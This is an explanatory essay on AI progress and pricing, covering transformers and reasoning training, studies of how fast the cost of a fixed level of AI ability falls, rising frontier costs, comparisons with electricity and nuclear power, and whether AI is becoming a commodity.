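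Their figures also give a rough idea of what would have happened without the transformer. To match an early transformer trained on a typical 2023 budget, a developer using LSTMs would have needed more than 352 times the compute. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so closing the gap through spending alone would have taken over four more years. The real delay would probably have been longer, because LSTM training is very hard to spread over many chips. In principle, though, more spending could have made up for the lack of the transformer.

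### Training models to reason

The main ingredients of reasoning models were also familiar. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models gave better answers if they wrote out their working. Some had already trained models on successful solutions the models had written themselves. The new step in OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, was to apply reinforcement learning to this written reasoning on a large scale.

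OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with its R1 model four months later. In one experiment, its researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in a set format, without showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. DeepSeek also reported that two more elaborate approaches, scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, did not work well.

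Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much reasoning training improved models. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute, although o1 probably took less than 20% more compute to train than GPT-4o did. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from longer thinking, which used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. About 10% of the tests Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement. The weak results included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken.

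Nobody could have predicted from past spending on text prediction that so little extra training would bring a ninefold gain. OpenAI had planned to "solve RL" since its early days, but the plan didn't include a method, and reaching the goal took about eight years. Once the method worked, spending did bring predictable gains, as the o1 charts showed. The early gains also took unusually little compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3. Reasoning training now takes up a large share of the whole training budget, so its compute can no longer grow at that rate.

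Past gains also came partly from scale. Anson Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Reasoning training was an old idea that became useful because developers had spent heavily on larger models, and no one could be sure beforehand how large a model it needed.

### Were these advances engineering?

Both cases began as open science and turned into engineering, judged by whether money and effort bring predictable progress. Before 2017, nobody could have predicted when a better design than the LSTM would arrive, even with a larger budget. Three years after the transformer, Kaplan's team could predict how its error would fall with more compute. Hoffmann's correction, the second-largest gain in the table, was engineering from the start, because the team found it by training hundreds of models and measuring the results.

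Someone who believes AI needs only engineering can describe the same events differently. The researchers who developed the transformer and the reasoning models combined known parts and tested them on standard tasks, as engineers do, without needing a theory of how minds create explanations. A company that pays for hundreds of such experiments might reasonably expect one to succeed every few years, much as a drug company expects a few of its compounds to work. The trend in the best models' scores gives this view some support. A forecaster who had extended it in September 2024, just before o1, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

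However, two large successes in seven years are far too few to establish a rate, and companies rarely publish their failures. It is also unclear whether the transformer counts as a conceptual advance. It was a new idea about how to build a network, but its inventors were trying to translate sentences faster and better, and they offered no new account of learning or thought. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about what "conceptual advance" should mean.

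Studies of compute-equivalent gains compare how much compute two methods need to reach the same result, which is impossible if the older method could never reach it. They can therefore measure only ideas that more compute could have replaced. They cannot detect the need for other kinds of ideas, such as a way to learn a job over several months, if larger models never acquire one by themselves. Efficiency could keep improving tenfold a year on every existing test while that ability remained missing. Past gains therefore cannot show that no further idea is needed. Progress did need the transformer in 2017, but that does not prove that it needs another idea of that size now.

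## Price records: what a fixed level of ability costs

Better algorithms, data and chips also lower the price of abilities that models already have. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold every 12 months. Measured yearly falls range from 40% to 900-fold, largely because researchers priced different things over different periods. Meanwhile, running the best available model on a hard test has become several times more expensive each year.

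### Three ways to measure the price

The simplest measure is one model's list price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Statisticians call an average of such changes over many models a matched-model index. This index misses most of what buyers gain, because AI companies usually improve their offer by releasing a new model rather than cutting the price of an old one.

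A researcher can instead measure the fixed-ability price, which is the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen test score at each date. PYMNTS cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Only a buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model would save that much.

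A hedonic index covers the whole market while holding quality constant. Economists have long used this method for computers, which improve so fast that comparing this year's average price with last year's means little. They fit an equation such as:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is how much more a model costs for each extra unit of capability. The month effect is the difference in price between a given month and the first month for models of equal capability, so changes in it give the price trend.

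The three methods can produce very different results for the same market. Suppose a weak model costs $1 and a strong one $2 in January. By July neither price has changed, but a rival has released a model as capable as the strong one for $1. A matched-model index shows no fall, but the lowest price of strong performance has halved. The hedonic equation, fitted to all five prices, gives a fall of about 18%, because the old strong model is still on sale at $2.

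### The cheapest way to reach a score

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published the highest estimates of how fast prices have fallen. They found that the price per token of the cheapest model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the test and the score. Their data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

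In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

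| Benchmark | What it tests | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software estimate is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes a rise. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models, but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

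The team attributes about a threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. They estimated this from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Any company can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a 1.4-fold fall. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms. The mathematics test gives almost the same result.

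This estimate is less secure than the agreement between the two tests suggests, because it depends on which models are included. When the team included all open-weight models, not just those that improved on earlier ones in score or cost, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold, less than cheaper chips alone would explain. The team suggests that many of those models may have been built for speed or for other kinds of work. Even so, the figure of 3 applies only to the most cost-efficient open models.

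*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI by Roodman and Luke Emberson, estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They also calculated the cost of answering whole questions, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used GPQA Diamond, the OTIS mathematics test, the three easier tiers of FrontierMath (a research-level mathematics test), chess puzzles and a set of mystery game puzzles.

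Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example from GPQA Diamond in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. The scale sets random guessing at zero, so 75% on this four-option test means answering about 81% of questions correctly. At Luna's reduced price, 0.04 cents buys 2,000 input tokens or a smaller number of the more expensive output tokens, so Luna must have answered with little written reasoning.

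The summary gives 31 January 2025 as o3's release date, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 in April. Either way, the price fell much faster than average, since a 725-fold drop in 18 months is about 80-fold a year.

The example is extreme partly because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches a score, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until rivals catch up. This explanation fits the faster falls that Gundlach's team found at high scores, but the Epoch report did not test it. Prices also fell more slowly on the games (7- to 10-fold a year) than on the mathematics tests (16- to 19-fold).

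Prices may have fallen more than the cost of supplying AI. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the summary, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall may be a subsidy to users. Open-weight models provide a partial check, because the companies that run them have less reason to sell below cost. Prices for the best of these models also fell more than fourfold a year, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

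### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. The study combines 21,024 list prices from 86 sellers of text and code models with a capability score for each model based on public benchmarks. A hedonic index from these data fell by about 40% a year per token between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. A matched-model index fell by only 7% a year over the same months.

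Better models account for the entire decline. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. One standard deviation of extra capability typically raised a model's price by about 75%. At that rate, the improvement was equivalent to a fall of 0.58 a year in the natural logarithm of the price. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in the average price leaves a fall of 0.51, which means that prices at constant quality fell by about 40% a year (e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.6).

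The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, largely because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 5% or so, though the data are also compatible with a modest fall. Zhu warns that the record is too short and uneven to support a forecast. It also ends before the price cuts of November 2026.

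Zhu's paper also includes an index of the price per completed task, but Zhu could not tell whether that price rose or fell. The data had only one count of the tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu therefore withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The inconclusive result does not contradict the 13-fold fall in the Epoch report, because the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs there.

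### Why the estimates disagree

The differences compound quickly. The table shows what each rate would do to a task that costs $3,000 today.

| Study | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2025 | Cheapest token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold | $37 to less than a cent |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Whole test at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | $120 to $30 |
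| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | $18 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens across the whole market | 40% | $1,080 |

The $1,080 figure is based on the assumption that the task always takes the same number of tokens. The $18 figure is based on Epoch's average rate. If the task had only just become possible and its price fell quickly at first and then more slowly, following Epoch's pattern, it would cost roughly $10 after two years.

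The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods. Gundlach's team suspects that prices fell unusually fast in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, which Cottier's data partly include and theirs do not. However, this cannot explain most of the difference from Zhu's result. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted OECD index that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. This is about 59% a year, much closer to Zhu's 40% than to a 13-fold fall.

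Another reason is that the cheapest offer is not typical of the market. A single new model can be much cheaper for a given score while dozens of older models stay on sale at their old prices. In the one case Zhu could check, buyers moved towards better offers. Among 56 models sold through the online marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the index fell about 7-fold over a year when every model counted equally, and over 20-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, but the result suggests that an unweighted index may understate what buyers saved.

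The difference between the cheapest offer and the market is only part of the explanation. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above two fixed levels of capability. It fell by 37% a year for models better than the median of January 2025, and by 57% for those in the top quarter. Even the faster decline is only 2.3-fold a year. Prices may have fallen slowly partly because these levels were not new. Gundlach's team and the Epoch report both found much slower falls for abilities that had been available for longer or that weaker models already had.

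A study can find a faster or slower fall in price depending on whether it counts tokens or tasks. Reasoning models use more tokens per answer, which Gundlach's team gives as one reason its estimates are lower than Cottier's. But a strong new model can match an old score with very little reasoning, as Luna did, and then the cost per task falls faster than the price per token. The Epoch report looked for these savings, but a user who leaves the model on its highest reasoning setting will not get them.

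A small new model trained on a test's questions may reach a high score cheaply without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman list this among the limits of their study, and also warn that a good score is not the same as useful work. Neither study includes the cost of retries or of a person who checks the answers.

Zhu checked how much this affects the hedonic index. The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if later models had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 40% to 29%, and the interval around the new estimate included a small price rise.

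The estimate can change while the ranking stays the same because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are. In one version of the calculation, one standard deviation of extra capability made a model 2.7 times as expensive when capability was measured on all ten benchmarks, but 1.6 times as expensive without the six suspect ones. With the lower figure, the same improvement in new models counts as a much smaller fall in price. Across all the versions Zhu tried, the estimated yearly fall ranged from 29% to 59%.

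A company that checks every few months for the cheapest model that can do a well-defined job can expect the price it pays to fall by closer to 5- to 13-fold a year than 40%, at least while the ability is fairly new. A company that stayed with one model would have saved about 7% a year if that model's price had followed Zhu's matched-model index. Altman's tenfold rule therefore describes the fall in the lowest price for a given score reasonably well, but not the fall in AI prices in general.

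### The best available performance gets more expensive

The cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The best models were often larger, and they reasoned for longer. If the price of a given amount of reasoning falls tenfold but a better score needs a hundred times as much reasoning, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The rise is clear from the data, but its rate is uncertain because the team had only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests.

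About half of the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. The team measured how much scores rose each year, both overall and among models that cost the same to run. On their logarithmic scale, the gain was 1.30 overall but 0.68 at constant cost. A model that started at 50% would reach about 79% after a year of the overall trend, but only 66% at constant cost.

This result applies to the models that offered the best score for their cost. Among the seven models that set overall records, controlling for cost made no difference to the trend, though seven models are hardly enough to separate the effect of cost from that of time. On the other two tests, spending was associated with a smaller share of the gains, 15% to 20%. Gundlach and colleagues think this may be because reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and programming without directly making them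 more expensive to run.

At more recent prices, the last few points of performance are expensive. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on an index of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. That was up from $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5, even though Anthropic had since cut one of its charges by 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about a third as much as these models and scored 61 on the index, compared with 66 for Fable 5.1.

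The trend may not be permanent. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about a twentieth of the cost. If that is accurate, a better score can also be cheaper. A single comparison by the seller is weak evidence against a trend across three benchmarks, but the data for those benchmarks end in November 2025 and include few record-setting models.

Toby Ord expects the burden of inference costs to last. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers, so customers pay for the improvement every time they use it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

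Both can be right, because each new level of performance may start out expensive and then become cheap. Suppose the best model costs $1 per question this year. If the cost of the best performance triples each year and the price of a fixed level falls tenfold, next year's best model will cost $3 per question, and its performance will be available for $1 about six months later. If the cost of the best instead rises 18-fold and the price of a fixed level falls fivefold, next year's best model will cost $18, and the wait will be nearly two years. Buyers who can wait get high performance cheaply, but buyers who always need the best model, such as a company trying to find software flaws before attackers do, keep paying more.

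How much customers pay depends on which of these they choose. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) describes an index by the firm Silicon Data that tracks users' spending on tokens. The index nearly doubled after its launch in December 2025, then fell almost 20% from its peak in May. Silicon Data warns against reading it as a price, because it also changes when customers switch between cheap and expensive models. Total spending roughly doubled in a year, even though token prices had dropped by more than 90% since 2023.

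### What a puzzle cost on ARC-AGI-1

The best-known expensive record was set on ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's puzzle tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, far above any earlier model. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task.

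That figure is an estimate, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, has revised it more than once. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ARC Prize now thought the cost might be around $30,000, based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model that used a lot of computing power. In December 2025, ARC Prize used $4,500 when it announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. It later verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

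The price fell about 390-fold in one year, from $4,500 to $11.64, with a slightly better score. Using the other two estimates for o3, the fall would be about 260-fold or 2,600-fold. All three are well above even the 75-fold yearly rate that Epoch found for newly reached scores. Developers have also had time to train their models on similar puzzles, which may explain part of the fall.

The starting point was also unusually wasteful, because o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times in the record run. A smaller run with six attempts per puzzle scored about 76% using 1/172 as much computing power. If the full run cost $4,500 per task, the smaller one cost about $26. GPT-5.2 Pro scored nearly 15 points higher than the smaller run for a little less than half the price.

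## Comparison with electricity: whether AI is a commodity

Altman's comparison with electricity goes beyond the price records, because it implies that people will buy AI as they buy power, in standard units and without caring much who supplies it. A famous forecast about electricity also failed, for a reason that applies to AI too.

### Why nuclear power was never too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later claimed that he meant fusion, then a secret research programme. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss's papers contain no evidence for this. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about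 power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors). He repeated the forecast and compared such power to water, which he said was already too cheap to meter.

Power companies objected at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium had been free, customers would have had to pay for the power station, the lines and the staff.

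The power station turned out to be the main expense. About two-thirds of the cost of generating nuclear power is fixed, and much of that is interest on construction loans, so delays are very costly. At 8% interest, a dollar borrowed ten years before a plant opens grows to a debt of $2.16 by the time it opens. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost roughly $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion.

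Sellers may also leave a good unmetered even when it isn't nearly free. New York City charged many buildings for water according to their size until the 1980s, when it introduced meters to encourage conservation. OpenAI similarly charges a flat $20 a month for a subscription that includes GPT-6.2 Astra. A flat fee works for conversations because few people can type fast enough to use much computing power, but software agents can use much more because they can work all night.

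### What a price contains besides electricity

Electricity is a small running cost for AI compared with the cost of the equipment, much like uranium in nuclear power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.34 watt-hours that Altman gives for an average query cost about 0.003 cents. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, last four years and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, running them constantly takes about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, or $4,900 of electricity. The hardware costs about eight times as much, which brings the total for the query to about 0.03 cents, excluding the building, the staff and the hours when the chip is idle.

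The seller also has to recover the cost of training. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, writes the total cost of a token as:

cost per token = training cost / tokens served over the model's lifetime + running cost per token

If a model costs $1 billion to train and produces 1,000 trillion tokens before it is replaced, its price has to include $1 per million tokens to cover training. Xing expects training to become a minor part of the price for successful models. That requires customers to keep using a model for a long time, but OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra about two months after launching it. The price also has to cover research on the next model and, eventually, a profit.

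At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, about 150 times as much as the electricity for Altman's average query. If an agent produces 10 million tokens on a large programming job, and its electricity use grows in proportion, the job uses 6.8 kilowatt-hours, worth 68 cents, and the customer pays $100. The comparison is rough, because Altman's figure dates from 2025 and describes other models. But even if the price fell to the cost of electricity, a company that ran 10,000 such jobs a day would owe $6,800 a day, and its supplier would certainly want to charge by usage.

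Altman forecasts that the price of AI will approach that of electricity. This would require automation to make chips and data centres very cheap. It might, but nuclear engineers also expected to learn to build reactors cheaply, and reactors remained expensive.

### How fast light and power became cheaper

Light is a better precedent than nuclear power. The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimate that its price in the United Kingdom, adjusted for inflation, fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, or about 4% a year on average. Their measure resembles a fixed-ability price because it gives the cost of a fixed amount of light, whether from a candle, a gas lamp or an electric bulb.

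The price of electricity itself fell less. American households paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1930, or more than a dollar in today's money. By 1970 they paid about 2 cents, or roughly 18 cents in today's money, which is close to what they pay now. The price stopped falling around 1970, when power stations had little more to gain from greater size and higher steam temperatures, and fuel prices then rose sharply.

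AI prices have fallen far faster. At the Epoch report's average of 13-fold a year, AI would match two centuries of progress in lighting in a little over three years. At the 40% annual decline that Zhu found across the whole market, it would take almost 16 years. However, the AI record covers less than four years, and even a fall lasting several decades can end, as it did for electricity.

### Does AI meet the conditions for a commodity?

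Electricity was a utility long before it was a commodity. For most of the twentieth century, households had to buy it from a single local company at a price regulators set or approved. Xing dates the opening of competitive wholesale markets to the 1990s, starting with the Nordic exchange Nord Pool in 1993. Altman's remark that people will "buy from us on a meter" fits the older arrangement better. To be a commodity, AI would need a standard unit, interchangeable suppliers, low switching costs, an open market and a price that moves with supply and demand.

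Xing argues that the token is already a standard unit and designs a futures contract around a "Standard Inference Token". A futures contract fixes the price of a later delivery, so a software company could use one to protect itself against rising AI prices. In Xing's simulation of a surge in demand, the contracts make a company's computing costs 62% to 78% less volatile. This result depends on buyers and sellers having a standard token to trade.

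No such token exists yet. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model. Xing replies that crude oil also comes in different grades, such as Brent and Dubai, and still has a futures market. But a laboratory can measure an oil's density and sulphur content, and those measurements mean the same thing every year. A grade of AI would have to be based on test scores, which developers can train for. It would also become outdated quickly, since a contract for delivery in a year might cover a level of ability that few people still wanted.

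An hour's use of a particular chip is a better standard unit, because the chip can do the same amount of arithmetic no matter who owns it. Xing also considers futures on chip use. If these futures succeeded, computing power would become a commodity, but the models that run on it might not.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to test whether suppliers are interchangeable. If buyers cared only about measured ability, models with equal scores would have similar prices, but in December 2025 prices at nearly any score differed by up to a hundredfold. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score, yet they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter that month, down from 45% in August. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI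 Economy*, also found that closed models supplied about 80% of tokens, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so neither share describes AI use in general.

Buyers may pay more for closed models because the scores don't measure something important, such as reliability, or because they worry about privacy or trust a familiar brand. Evidence from November 2026 gives some support to the first explanation. In OpenAI's own charts, GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's models have mostly similar top scores, while OpenAI's models cost much less to reach a given score. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most users' feedback on Astra was negative, mainly because it often misjudges what the user wants. This is one blogger's reading of early reactions, but it shows how models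 with similar test scores can still be poor substitutes for each other.

The discount on open models may also have shrunk. In July 2026, the investor Tunguz calculated that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. His comparison doesn't contradict the earlier estimate, because it uses only one closed model and doesn't hold ability constant, but it suggests that the estimate is a poor guide to what a buyer would save by choosing a leading open model today.

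The closest thing to a commodity is a single open-weight model that many companies run. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models that at least ten companies offered, and some had more than 20 hosts. The number of companies selling access to models grew from 27 to 90 in about a year. But the price of the same model varied a lot between hosts. Faster service tended to cost more, and some hosts may have limited prompt length or run the model at lower numerical precision. Closed models had almost the same price everywhere, probably because their developers' contracts required it, so uniform prices do not always indicate a competitive market.

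Switching between AI suppliers is easy in principle. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach says that most major suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, and that free software lets a customer switch among more than 100 suppliers by changing one setting. The main exception, he says, is a model that a company has further trained on its own data. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), who sell software for connecting AI agents, add in *The Headless Firm* that a company's central records can tie it to a supplier even when the connections are standard.

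Customer behaviour is harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their usage. Switching may be difficult, or each firm may have found the model that suits it. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, the most popular model usually lost its lead within a few months, and none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Customers there switch often, but mostly to a model that is better or suits the job better. Switching to save money would be more typical of a commodity.

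AI also has nothing like electricity's spot price, the price for immediate delivery, which can change every few minutes. Sellers publish a price and tend to keep it. On OpenRouter, weighted by usage, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks and open models' prices in 10.5%. Stable prices are convenient for customers, but a shortage may then lead to slower service or usage limits instead of higher prices.

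### How far behind open-weight models are

An ability can become a commodity only when several companies can supply it, so the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models roughly measures how long a developer can be the only supplier of an ability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been about four months behind, or 8 points on its capabilities index, since January.

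More recent estimates depend on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a similar lag in computer security for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

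| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

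The latest estimate of the general lag, about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is no greater than the May estimate. It may understate the lag, because developers of open models can optimise for the popular tests that go into a general score. The longer lags in the two specialised areas are consistent with this, though those skills may be harder to copy.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. Many leading open models come from China, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, which could make its models harder to imitate. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. A nine-month lag would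 delay competition, but an ability would still spread beyond its first developer within a year.

Developers can restrict an ability only until open models catch up. Some developers reserve their models' strongest computer security functions for approved customers. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

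### DeepMind's argument for "cognitive industrialization"

Genewein and colleagues argue that today's AI abilities are highly likely to become a commodity even if the best models stop improving. They start from their forecast that the computing cost of a fixed task will fall at least fourfold each year. One of their examples of work that could become cheap is translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language, which AI has already done in under two weeks.

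They argue that cheap and widely available AI would lead to standard services and interchangeable suppliers, as mechanical industrialisation did for manufactured goods. In what they call "cognitive industrialization", companies could automate much of their mental work. This would not require AGI, because people could still do whatever the machines could not. Those tasks might then become a bottleneck that limits the value of cheap AI.

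The first half of the argument is convincing. The price of reaching a given test score has mostly fallen at least as fast as the researchers assume. Open-weight models also support it, because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

The second half is weaker, because cheap goods often remain distinct. Restaurant meals and mobile phones have been mass-market products for decades, and customers still care who makes them. In the OpenRouter data, most users did not choose open models, even though they were much cheaper. AI is most likely to become a standard service where buyers can easily check the result, as with turning speech into text. The quality of legal advice is harder to check, so a company that wants it from an AI would have more reason to pay for a name it trusts.

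Genewein and colleagues also give reasons why the average price of AI might fall less than they forecast. More advanced models might need much more computing power, and much useful work might require those models. Developers might also use a large share of the new capacity for their own research. In contests such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders would both use more AI as it became cheaper, and neither could safely rely on last year's model. These objections apply much more to the price of the best AI available at any given time than to the price of what AI can already do today.

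### Shortages and growing demand

Demand for AI can grow much faster than supply. Xing estimates that building a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months and expanding chip production takes about 24 months, while one popular application can multiply use within days. Xing therefore expects token prices to fall more slowly for a time, with occasional rises, and then to swing up and down after 2027 as electricity prices do. Altman's October 2026 remark about constrained supply supports the concern about shortages, although he has an interest in persuading investors to pay for more capacity.

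Governments cause some shortages. According to Tom's Hardware, the new American rules left data centres in parts of Asia with spare chips, while Z.ai allegedly had to delay releases because it could not get enough computing power. The market is therefore not fully open, and a global surplus of chips would not necessarily make AI cheap everywhere.

Shortages of computing power threaten access to today's AI abilities less than access to the best models. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a fixed task threefold each year, the price of computing would have to triple every year to keep the task's cost constant. Gundlach's team found that the threefold figure is uncertain, but even a 1.5-fold gain would offset a 50% rise in the price of computing. A company that wants the best model can't rely on these savings, because each new model tends to need more computing power than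 the last.

Cheaper AI could worsen the shortages. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. This Jevons effect depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, customers use more but spend the same. At 1.1, a tenfold price cut raises use about 12.6-fold and spending by 26%. At 2, the same cut raises use a hundredfold and spending tenfold.

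Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand just above 1 from daily price changes at companies that host the same model. They conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. The estimate includes customers who moved from one host to another, so demand across the whole market probably responded less. But it cannot include products that developers will build only after AI has been cheap for a year or two, and a long-run Jevons effect depends on those products.

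Spending on AI is rising. Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which would come to about $280 billion across the private sector. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI, a narrower category, in the earlier period of the year to June 2026. Neither figure isolates the effect of lower prices, because AI also became more capable and more firms learned to use it.

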